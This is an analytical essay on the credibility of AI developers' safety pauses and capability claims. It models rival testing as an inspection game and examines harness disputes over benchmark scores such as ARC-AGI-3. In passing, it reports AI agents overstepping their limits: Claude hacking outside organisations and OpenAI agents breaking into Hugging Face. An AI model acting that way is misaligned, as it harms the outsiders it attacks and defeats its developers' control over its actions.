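A motive listed in the last column may not have been the real one. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive and didn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believed that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

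The biological filters are the best evidence on the list because outsiders can observe their cost. A biologist knows when a request is refused, and so does the competitor that wins the biologist's business. The cost also recurs with every refusal, although Anthropic could end it by loosening the filters. 凤凰网 reports that an update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. The update lowered the cost to Anthropic, but it does not show that the company became less careful, because a more accurate filter can stop fewer harmless questions and the same number of dangerous ones.

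Calvin's list had nine items. Four concerned the race for more capable models: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Two concerned looser rules: the removal of the pledge to pause, and a separate, weaker compliance framework that Calvin thought placed no binding limits on models used inside the company. The other three were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

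Amodei said the first four were ordinary business from before he called for a slower pace. He defended the looser rules as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better. He also argued that his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

Weighing the two lists against each other can't settle the matter, because an act is informative only if one kind of developer would do it and the other wouldn't. A reckless developer would buy as much computing power as it could, but so would a cautious one that shared Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by example. The chip team and the computing deals therefore fit both accounts of Anthropic. The looser rules and the draft bill are more damaging to the cautious account, since they reduced what others could hold the company to, and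 a developer that expected to act cautiously anyway would have had less reason to want that freedom. Even a cautious developer might want some flexibility, though, in case it finds that it wrote a bad rule.

凤凰网 reports that Calvin also suggested Anthropic's staff would have condemned the same nine acts if OpenAI had committed them. Asking how an act would be judged if a rival had done it is a fair test, and it applies equally to the sacrifices.

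### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI also made visible sacrifices in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models by late September. When the AP asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited this pause. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

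Customers can see that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how much revenue it would have earned. They could still buy its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Only OpenAI, its staff and the suppliers of its computing power can confirm that a training run stopped, and a supplier that sees busy chips may not know what the chips are running.

These decisions also followed serious incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September the public knew that others had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Continuing to train now risked lawsuits, regulation or another embarrassment. Suppose a developer could expect to lose 5 a month from such trouble if it kept training. The reckless developer, which loses 4 a month by waiting, would then be 1 a month better off pausing. OpenAI may well have paused out of concern for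 safety, but a reckless company in its position would have had good reason to pause too.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how closely it follows its developer's intentions). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of caution than a pause after an accident would be. But Anthropic had incidents that year, including three in which Claude hacked outside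 organisations, and only people with access to its records can tell how far they influenced the decision.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the actual loss may be smaller. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic could use the idle chips for something else. Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) discussed this possibility. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that a sham pause would prompt an employee to blow the whistle. A third doubted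 that Anthropic would sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain.

With the earlier figures, a reckless developer would lose 6 from a six-week delay (about a month and a half) and gain trust worth 12, so it would delay too. For so short a delay to distinguish reckless developers from careful ones, a reckless developer would have to lose at least 8 a month, or two-thirds of the value of being trusted. That is a demanding condition, though a very close race could meet it.

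Anthropic also had a strong financial reason to want to be trusted that month. It had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The essay contained other news, including that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from outside suppliers, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it does make it hard to argue that the delay obviously cost shareholders money. There were political motives as well. Experts and former government evaluators had told the Associated Press in September that the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, and the delay was due to end in January, when a new Congress would take office.

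The transfer of staff is harder to explain as routine. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities teams, were to follow. Researchers working on safety have less time to improve the next model's abilities. Staff can confirm whether the moves happened, and so can the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed, if they have enough access. But some of the work also has commercial value, because stolen weights would be a disaster for shareholders whatever they thought about safety.

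Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before it used a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to make every frontier developer wait an initial 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. It makes economic sense for the voluntary wait to be shorter, because a developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which mostly doesn't happen when they all wait.

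### The promise to pause

According to Diario TI, Amodei presented all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic had already made a more binding promise and withdrawn it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for training and releasing more dangerous models, had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

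The original promise was an attempt by Anthropic to tie its hands. Suppose that a pause would cost a developer 15 and that openly breaking its promise to pause would cost it 20 in lost trust. The developer would pause, because that costs less. But if it could first rewrite the promise at a cost of 5 in bad publicity, it would do that instead. A developer will keep a promise it can revise only while keeping it costs less than revising it, and a pause is likely to cost the most when rivals are close behind.

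Anthropic never hid that it might revise its policy. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) described such promises as early attempts that companies should test and improve, since waiting for mature methods could take decades. Karnofsky thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. By that standard, a revision isn't a breach, and some revisions are good signs. The standard is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know whether a promise will hold under pressure, because a developer can publish a new version after learning something or after giving in to pressure.

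Amodei's stated reason was flexibility. He also argued more broadly that Anthropic has more influence over the industry's standards while it is at the frontier, so stopping alone could leave the race to less careful companies. One of the LessWrong commenters put rough numbers on this reasoning. If things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 per cent when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and a reckless developer could make the same argument.

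The change makes Anthropic's next promise less valuable because, as Patell and Guest observe, a pledge is more credible when it comes from somebody with a record of restraint. The November delay counts in Anthropic's favour, since without the old pledge the company had more freedom to carry on. It is also free to end the delay. Amodei said that the company would extend it if its safety work was not good enough by January, but Anthropic itself will decide whether the work is good enough.

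In his essay, Amodei also made a broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in a second post on thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei expected the company to recognise when it had reached that point and then act on it. Amodei named no test result or event that would convince him that this point had come, so an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

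## When it pays a rival to test a claim

Outsiders can't test Anthropic's promise to stop, but they can test many other claims. The people best equipped to do so often work for rivals, which have the staff, the chips and a reason to want the claims to be false. Tests cost money, so a rival will pay for one only if it thinks it has a good enough chance of catching a bluff. A developer considering a bluff will weigh how likely its rivals are to test.

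Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject from work on arms control in the 1960s to its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Developers can lie in an inspection game, unlike in the disclosure models.

### Solving the game

Suppose that 60 per cent of developers can truthfully claim some ability, and always do. The other 40 per cent lack the ability and either bluff or keep quiet, which earns them nothing. A bluff earns 10 if nobody tests it and loses 30 if a rival exposes it. There is one rival, which can't tell a bluff from a truthful claim without a test. A test costs it 1 and always gives the right answer. Exposing a bluff earns the rival 5, and confirming a truthful claim earns it nothing. (These numbers, and those in the variations below, are illustrations.)

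If the rival tested every claim, no developer would bluff, and the rival would do better to stop testing, because each test would cost it 1 and only confirm that a claim was true. If it never tested, every developer without the ability would bluff, and 40 per cent of claims would be false. A test would then earn 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 on average, so the rival would start testing again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the rival tests some claims at random and some of the developers without the ability bluff.

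Write q for the chance that the rival tests a claim, b for the gain from an untested bluff and L for the loss from an exposed one. A bluff is worth (1 − q)b − qL on average. If that were above zero, every developer without the ability would bluff, and if it were below zero none would. It must therefore equal zero, which gives

q = b/(b + L) = 10/40 = 25 per cent.

The rival must also be indifferent. Write c for the cost of a test, g for the reward for exposing a bluff and s for the share of claims that are false. A test earns sg − c on average, and this is zero when

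s = c/g = 1/5 = 20 per cent.

It remains to find how often developers bluff. Write p for the share of developers that have the ability and β for the chance that one without it bluffs. Truthful claims then come from a share p of all developers and bluffs from a share (1 − p)β, so

(1 − p)β / (p + (1 − p)β) = c/g, which gives β = pc / ((1 − p)(g − c)).

With these numbers, β = 0.6/(0.4 × 4) = 37.5 per cent.

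In an example with 400 developers, 240 make truthful claims and 60 bluff. The rival tests 75 of these 300 claims and exposes 15 bluffs, which earns it 75, equal to the cost of the tests. The other 45 bluffs succeed and earn a total of 450, equal to the total that the 15 exposed bluffers lose.

This equilibrium exists only if b and L are positive and c is less than (1 − p)g, which is 2 here. If a test costs more than that, the rival won't run one even when everybody who could bluff does so. At a cost of 3, for example, nobody tests and 40 per cent of claims are false.

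Engineers who design systems in which strangers check one another's computations face the same problem. *opML* (2024), which describes such a system for machine-learning results on a blockchain, calls it the verifier's dilemma: checking is wasted effort when everyone is honest, but once the checking stops, people have a reason to cheat. The equilibrium is again mixed, and cheating becomes more common as checking gets more expensive.

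### Heavier penalties and cheaper tests

The obvious remedy for bluffing is to punish it more severely. In this game that doesn't work.

| Change | Chance that the rival tests a claim | Share of developers without the ability that bluff | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Exposed bluff loses 90, not 30 | 10% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Test costs 0.5, not 1 | 25% | 16.7% | 10% |
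| Exposing a bluff earns 10, not 5 | 25% | 16.7% | 10% |

When the loss rises to 90, bluffing is no longer worth the risk at the old rate of testing, so developers bluff less. The rival then finds fewer bluffs and cuts back its testing until bluffing breaks even again. That happens when it tests 10 per cent of claims, because the expected gain from bluffing (0.9 × 10) then equals the expected loss (0.1 × 90). A cheaper test instead gives the rival reason to look for rarer bluffs, so developers have to bluff less before it stops finding tests worthwhile.

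With the heavier penalty, the rival tests 30 of the 300 claims and exposes 6 bluffs, down from 15. Someone who counted only the exposures might conclude that developers had become more honest, even though 60 of them still bluff. *Above a swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2018) makes the same point about science, where a field with no detected bad research may be one in which nobody checks. Exposed bluffs can also give a false picture of who bluffs. In the model in *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia), star scientists are more likely than average ones to commit fraud but less likely to be caught.

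The political scientist George Tsebelis made the argument about penalties famous in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He concluded that harsher sentences reduce policing and leave crime unchanged, and that governments should change the incentives of the police instead. For AI claims, this would mean making tests cheaper or rewarding whoever exposes a bluff.

Experiments support this theory only in part. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing earned 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the heavier punishment would cut inspections from 83 per cent to 20 per cent and leave theft at 50 per cent. Inspections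 fell less than predicted, and theft also fell. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people. Better rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which it doesn't predict.

So penalties probably deter some bluffing, partly because people don't fully work out their opponents' reasoning. Developers, who have lawyers and strategists, may behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory volunteers do, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

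*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, objects to the theory itself, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs aren't independent. The objection is especially strong when the inspector is a competitor. If exposure hurts a developer by driving customers away, some of them will go to the rival. Suppose the rival always gains a sixth of what the bluffer loses, which matches the original 5 and 30. When the loss triples to 90, the rival's reward triples to 15. The rival still tests only 10 per cent of claims, but the false share falls from 20 per cent to under 7. A fine paid to the government doesn't lower the false share in this way, because it adds to the bluffer's loss and gives the rival nothing.

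Developers can also make claims too vague to test, an option the game leaves out. In their experiments with AI agents, Mahmud and colleagues penalised a sender only when a reliable check contradicted one of its explicit claims.

### Testing by commitment

A rival tests claims only because it expects to catch somebody bluffing. If a tester can instead commit in advance to testing 26 per cent of claims, whatever it expects to find, a bluff is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 30 = −0.4, so nobody bluffs. Raising the testing rate from 25 to 26 per cent, and committing to it, cuts the number of bluffs from 60 to zero.

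But the tester then runs about 62 tests on 240 claims and confirms every claim it tests. A rival would lose the cost of those tests and soon stop, and developers would start bluffing again once they expected it to stop. Somebody has to pay for tests that find no false claims, and developers must be able to see that the tester is keeping its word. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who decides when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds everyone can verify. An audit law could also commit the tester to testing.

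Heavier penalties are useful when the tester is committed, because it no longer cuts back on testing when bluffs become rare. If a bluffer loses 90 when exposed, the tester needs to check only slightly more than 10 per cent of claims, or about 24 of the 240.

Most evaluators have a limited budget, and von Stengel's main subject is how to spread a few inspections over a longer period. Suppose an evaluator can afford one test and a developer will release two models, neither of which has the ability the developer would like to claim. As before, the developer loses three times as much from an exposed bluff as it gains from a successful one. If the evaluator is sure to test the first model, the developer waits and bluffs about the second. By von Stengel's formula, the evaluator should test the first claim with a probability of one in five, or very slightly more. The developer then gains nothing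 by bluffing about the first model instead of waiting. Four times out of five, the evaluator still has its test when the second model comes out, and the developer knows this, so it doesn't bluff then either. It bluffs only if it has seen the evaluator use its only test on the first model. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore deter much bluffing, but only while developers believe that it has a test left.

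Instead of testing at random, the two sides can agree beforehand which statements will trigger a check. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a firm whose investor can learn its earnings only through an expensive audit. Suppose that the firm owes the investor 50 and an audit costs 5. A firm that earned 80 pays the 50 and nobody audits it. A firm that earned 30 says it can't pay, undergoes the audit and hands over the remaining 25. A firm that earned 80 has no reason to say it can't pay, because the auditor would find the money. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind audits only low reports, and that random audits can do better still.

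Townsend's firm gains by understating its earnings, so the contract requires an audit when the firm reports low earnings. AI developers usually gain by overstating what a model can do or understating its dangers, so a contract with a customer or an agreement among developers should require checks on claims of high capability or low danger and let unflattering claims stand unchecked. A claim that a model has little of some ability would therefore need checking if the ability is dangerous, but not if it is commercial.

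This arrangement also depends on people keeping their word. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, a set of lecture notes, points out that Townsend's contract is not efficient after the fact. If only firms that really can't pay ask for audits, each audit costs 5 and confirms what everyone already believes. Both sides would rather skip it, but if they routinely did, the firm with 80 would also claim it couldn't pay.

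Developers or governments that want an agreement to last have a reason to share the cost of monitoring it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI but could each cheat secretly. The pause is sustainable only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater would need less and less time to get ahead, and the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. The exact durations depend on assumed values, but cheap monitoring is important regardless of those values.

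### Waiting for somebody else to test

A developer usually has several rivals, and when one of them exposes a bluff, the others benefit without paying for the test. Suppose there are four rivals, and each gains 5 whenever any of them exposes a bluff.

A bluffer cares only whether at least one of them tests, so the chance of that must still be 25 per cent. If each rival tests with probability r, independently of the others, then 1 − (1 − r)⁴ = 0.25, and r is about 6.9 per cent. A rival's own test makes a difference only if the other three haven't tested, which has a probability of (1 − r)³, or about 0.81. For a test to be worth its cost, the false share must satisfy

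s × 5 × 0.81 = 1, so s is about 25 per cent.

The share of claims that are false has risen from 20 per cent to 25 per cent, and about half of the developers without the ability now bluff, up from 37.5 per cent. Because each rival waits for the others to test, bluffs have to become more common before any of them finds a test worth paying for.

That increase is fairly small, and the false share would level off below 27 per cent however many rivals there were. Waiting does much more harm when tests are expensive. Suppose a test costs 1.9, just under the limit of 2. A single rival would still test a quarter of claims. Four rivals would test that many between them only if about 47 per cent of claims were false, but the false share can't exceed 40 per cent, even if everyone who could bluff did. So everyone who can bluff does, and the chance that any rival tests a given claim drops to about 7 per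 cent.

Rivals have more reason to test a claim if the credit goes only to those who do the work. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023), a study of another blockchain system, divides the reward among the checkers who find a false claim. With four rivals and a test cost of 1, that rule would reduce the share of claims that are false to about 22 per cent, because a rival that waits gets nothing. An AI developer that exposes a competitor probably keeps only part of the benefit. It gets the publicity, but the competitor's disappointed customers can go to any rival. The study also recommends increasing the deposits that checkers forfeit when they let a false claim through, but an AI developer faces no similar penalty for ignoring a rival's doubtful claim.

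Kiri and colleagues found the same temptation to free-ride in their model of science when many researchers could verify a result. They also found that rewarding verification improves the quality of research but may discourage scientists from starting new work.

### When a test misses a real ability

The test in the game is always right. Real tests can miss an ability, and the consequences depend on what the developer claimed.

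A developer that truthfully claims an ability but fails the test looks like a bluffer. Suppose a quarter of tests on truthful claims fail and one claim in five is false. Out of 100 tests, the 20 bluffs fail, but so do 20 of the 80 truthful claims, so a failed test leaves an even chance that the developer was telling the truth. If customers still treat every failure as proof of a bluff, a rival that gains 5 from each failure earns 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 on average from testing a truthful claim. That is more than the test costs, so the rival can profit by testing even when nobody bluffs. An honest developer with 10 to gain from passing and 30 to lose from failing could expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 from a claim that its rival was certain to test, so it might as well keep quiet.

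*Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on verification, says that both sides want to avoid false alarms. That is reasonable for a neutral inspectorate, but a competitor may welcome a false alarm. The usual safeguard is to settle the procedure first. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can raise false alarms and assumes that the inspector announces its procedure to the other side beforehand. For an AI model, that would mean agreeing on the harness, the number of attempts and the result that counts as a failure before anyone runs the test.

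A test can miss a dangerous ability that a developer falsely claims its model lacks. Suppose the test finds such an ability only half the time. Testing is then worthwhile for the rival only once 40 per cent of claims are false, instead of 20, so with these numbers every developer that could bluff does. A committed tester would have to check more than half of all claims to deter them. If the test found the ability only a fifth of the time, even checking every claim wouldn't be enough, because a bluff would still be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

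### Five predictions

These results suggest what to expect from real disputes between developers.

1. Tests cluster where they are cheap. Rivals and other outsiders should often rerun published scores on released models and seldom test claims about unreleased models or internal conduct, even when those claims matter more. Regular tests by rivals of one another's unreleased models would count against this prediction.

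2. Cheaper tests cut false claims. When a developer releases a model, or the code needed to repeat a result, its claims of that kind should become more accurate. Lowering the cost may do nothing if the test remains too expensive to be worth running, as it would in the game if the cost fell from 4 to 3. Lacetera and Zirulia also warn that cheaper verification may not reduce scientific fraud.

3. Rivals test too little, and neutral bodies fill the gap. The game explains why rivals hold back. It doesn't guarantee that a neutral body will appear, since somebody has to fund one, so the second half of the prediction depends on governments, donors or the developers themselves being willing to pay.

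4. Committed inspection deters better than occasional exposure. Claims that developers know an evaluator may check under a fixed rule should hold up more often than claims that only a chance investigation would catch. Successful inspection produces few scandals, so the figure to compare is the share of tested claims that fail, and not the number of exposures.

5. A rival's verbal dismissal is itself cheap talk. A rival gains when customers doubt a competitor, whether or not the competitor is bluffing, so it should dismiss true claims about as readily as false ones. A customer who thought that a claim had a 20 per cent chance of being false should still think so after hearing the dismissal, unless the rival has run a test or stated what result would prove it wrong.

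## Disputes over published test scores

Test scores on released models are among the easiest claims for a rival to check, so they should attract more challenges than most. But a rerun that gives a different number doesn't show that the developer was dishonest, because two honest testers can run what they both call the same model on the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) and get very different scores.

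### How a score is made

The tester first chooses a version of the model. Developers often sell a model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much work it does before answering, and the version they test before launch may differ from the one they sell. The tester then picks a harness, sets limits on time and money, and decides how many attempts the model gets at each question. On some benchmarks, a second AI model marks the answers. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training.

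Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports measurements of several of these effects in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The harness has such a large effect on this benchmark because it determines which tools the model has.

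How a test is set up matters less for plain questions and answers. When Epoch varied the prompt and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one OpenAI model's average ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. Chance could explain that range. If a model gets 77 per cent of 198 questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs, so there is little sign that developers exaggerate their scores on a test that almost anyone can repeat.

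The way testers access a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as failures. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on one benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch has tested OpenAI's models through an older interface, although OpenAI reports that its newer one improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 per cent.

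A test score can depend on how many attempts a model gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. Its score is about 30 per cent if four attempts are averaged, but 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴) if one success in four is enough. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI cut the number of answers in each majority vote on a mathematics test from 64 to 8 between its o1 and o3 models. It also finds that most of the SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic listed together in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 were not comparable with one another.

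Developers sometimes leave questions out of a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for o3 because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on all 500 would be about 67 per cent.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026 a dispute over harnesses changed which company appeared to have the best score on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, and it compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that owns it, publishes 25 of the games and keeps others "semi-private", which means it sends them only to developers' servers during a test.

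ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced on 24 July that Anthropic's new model had set a record of 30.2 per cent on the semi-private games. The foundation had tested it at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent.

OpenAI found this puzzling because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so it looked at how the model had played. ARC Prize had made this easier by publishing recordings of games, and OpenAI credited an earlier study by the foundation with prompting its own. That study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from the two models, which both scored below 0.5%.

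OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

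The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3 with Anthropic's 30.2, but OpenAI's score came from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. Scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3 on the public set and 7.8 on the semi-private one. If OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public one, it would rise to about 22, well below Opus 5's. If they added the same 25 points, it would rise to about 33, above Opus 5's. Neither estimate is reliable. OpenAI needed to run Sol with its own settings on the semi-private games to support its claim to the lead, and a fair comparison would also have given Opus 5 similar help with its memory.

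That help might have made a large difference. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 completed every level in the company's harness, although the company is reporting on its own product.

ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the way to compare developers fairly. François Chollet, its co-founder, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings "that are available to all API users". (An API lets other software use a model.) He said that using different settings for different developers could create a parity problem, but that he would accept this if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

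It seems right to distinguish a harness tuned to particular games from a setting that keeps a model's earlier reasoning. According to Noqta, a company blog, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 on another with a harness tuned to particular public games. A harness like that contains part of the answer. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games, and OpenAI's customers can use that setting too. OpenAI also named both settings and the set of games, so readers could see why its result differed from the official one. But ranking 38.3 against 30.2 was misleading.

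### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship both ways and published all the results on launch day, 3 September 2026. In its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games (the costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

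| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

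The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7 against 7.8. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and admits that the site's launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8, which credits the model with an improvement that partly came from the harness. The increase from 7.8 to 62.7 is still very large.

Even that comparison has some unresolved problems. As of November, ARC Prize's published testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run and uses a single run rather than an average. Every Astra run in the table cost more than the cap. If the foundation held Sol to it, Astra also had a larger budget. In the Standard scores, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and a single run at each level can't show whether that was luck.

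The 99.9 is instead evidence of how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, which makes it the more useful figure for a customer who will use those features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers could not access the adapter, while The Next Web says that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. OpenAI's July post told developers how to switch these features on, which supports The Next Web's account, at least for anyone building on OpenAI's models. A rival would have to supply equivalent features for its own model.

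Neither score shows that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

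### Scores that moved after publication

Other figures in OpenAI's launch post changed during the day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and later returned to 4.2. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, dropped from 87.8 to 78 and then settled at 83. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test doubled to 11.5, and OpenAI said it might reverse that change because the higher figure came from a level of effort that customers couldn't buy.

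The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best number. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates of the performance available to users. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that late adjustments are common because the model and the test settings are still changing in the last days before a launch, but he wants companies to explain such revisions. The archived pages show that OpenAI changed results without telling readers why, but they don't establish its motive.

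The change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is easier to interpret. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6 per cent, which is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9 per cent, the score at high effort. OpenAI disclosed in the launch post that its figures were the highest at any effort level. The six adapter runs average 98.3 per cent, so choosing the best one added about 1.6 points.

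### The best of 27

Choosing the best result inflates the score more when the results vary more or when there are more of them. Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a model, all of which would score 70 per cent on an endlessly long test. On a real test, each version's score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, at 76. The developer could honestly publish that score, since the model did get it, but the same model would probably score around 70 on a second test.

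Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the expected gain. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to one standard error, or 3 points.

Before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Singh and colleagues documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Yang and Chen say in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that Meta then released the best of the variants.

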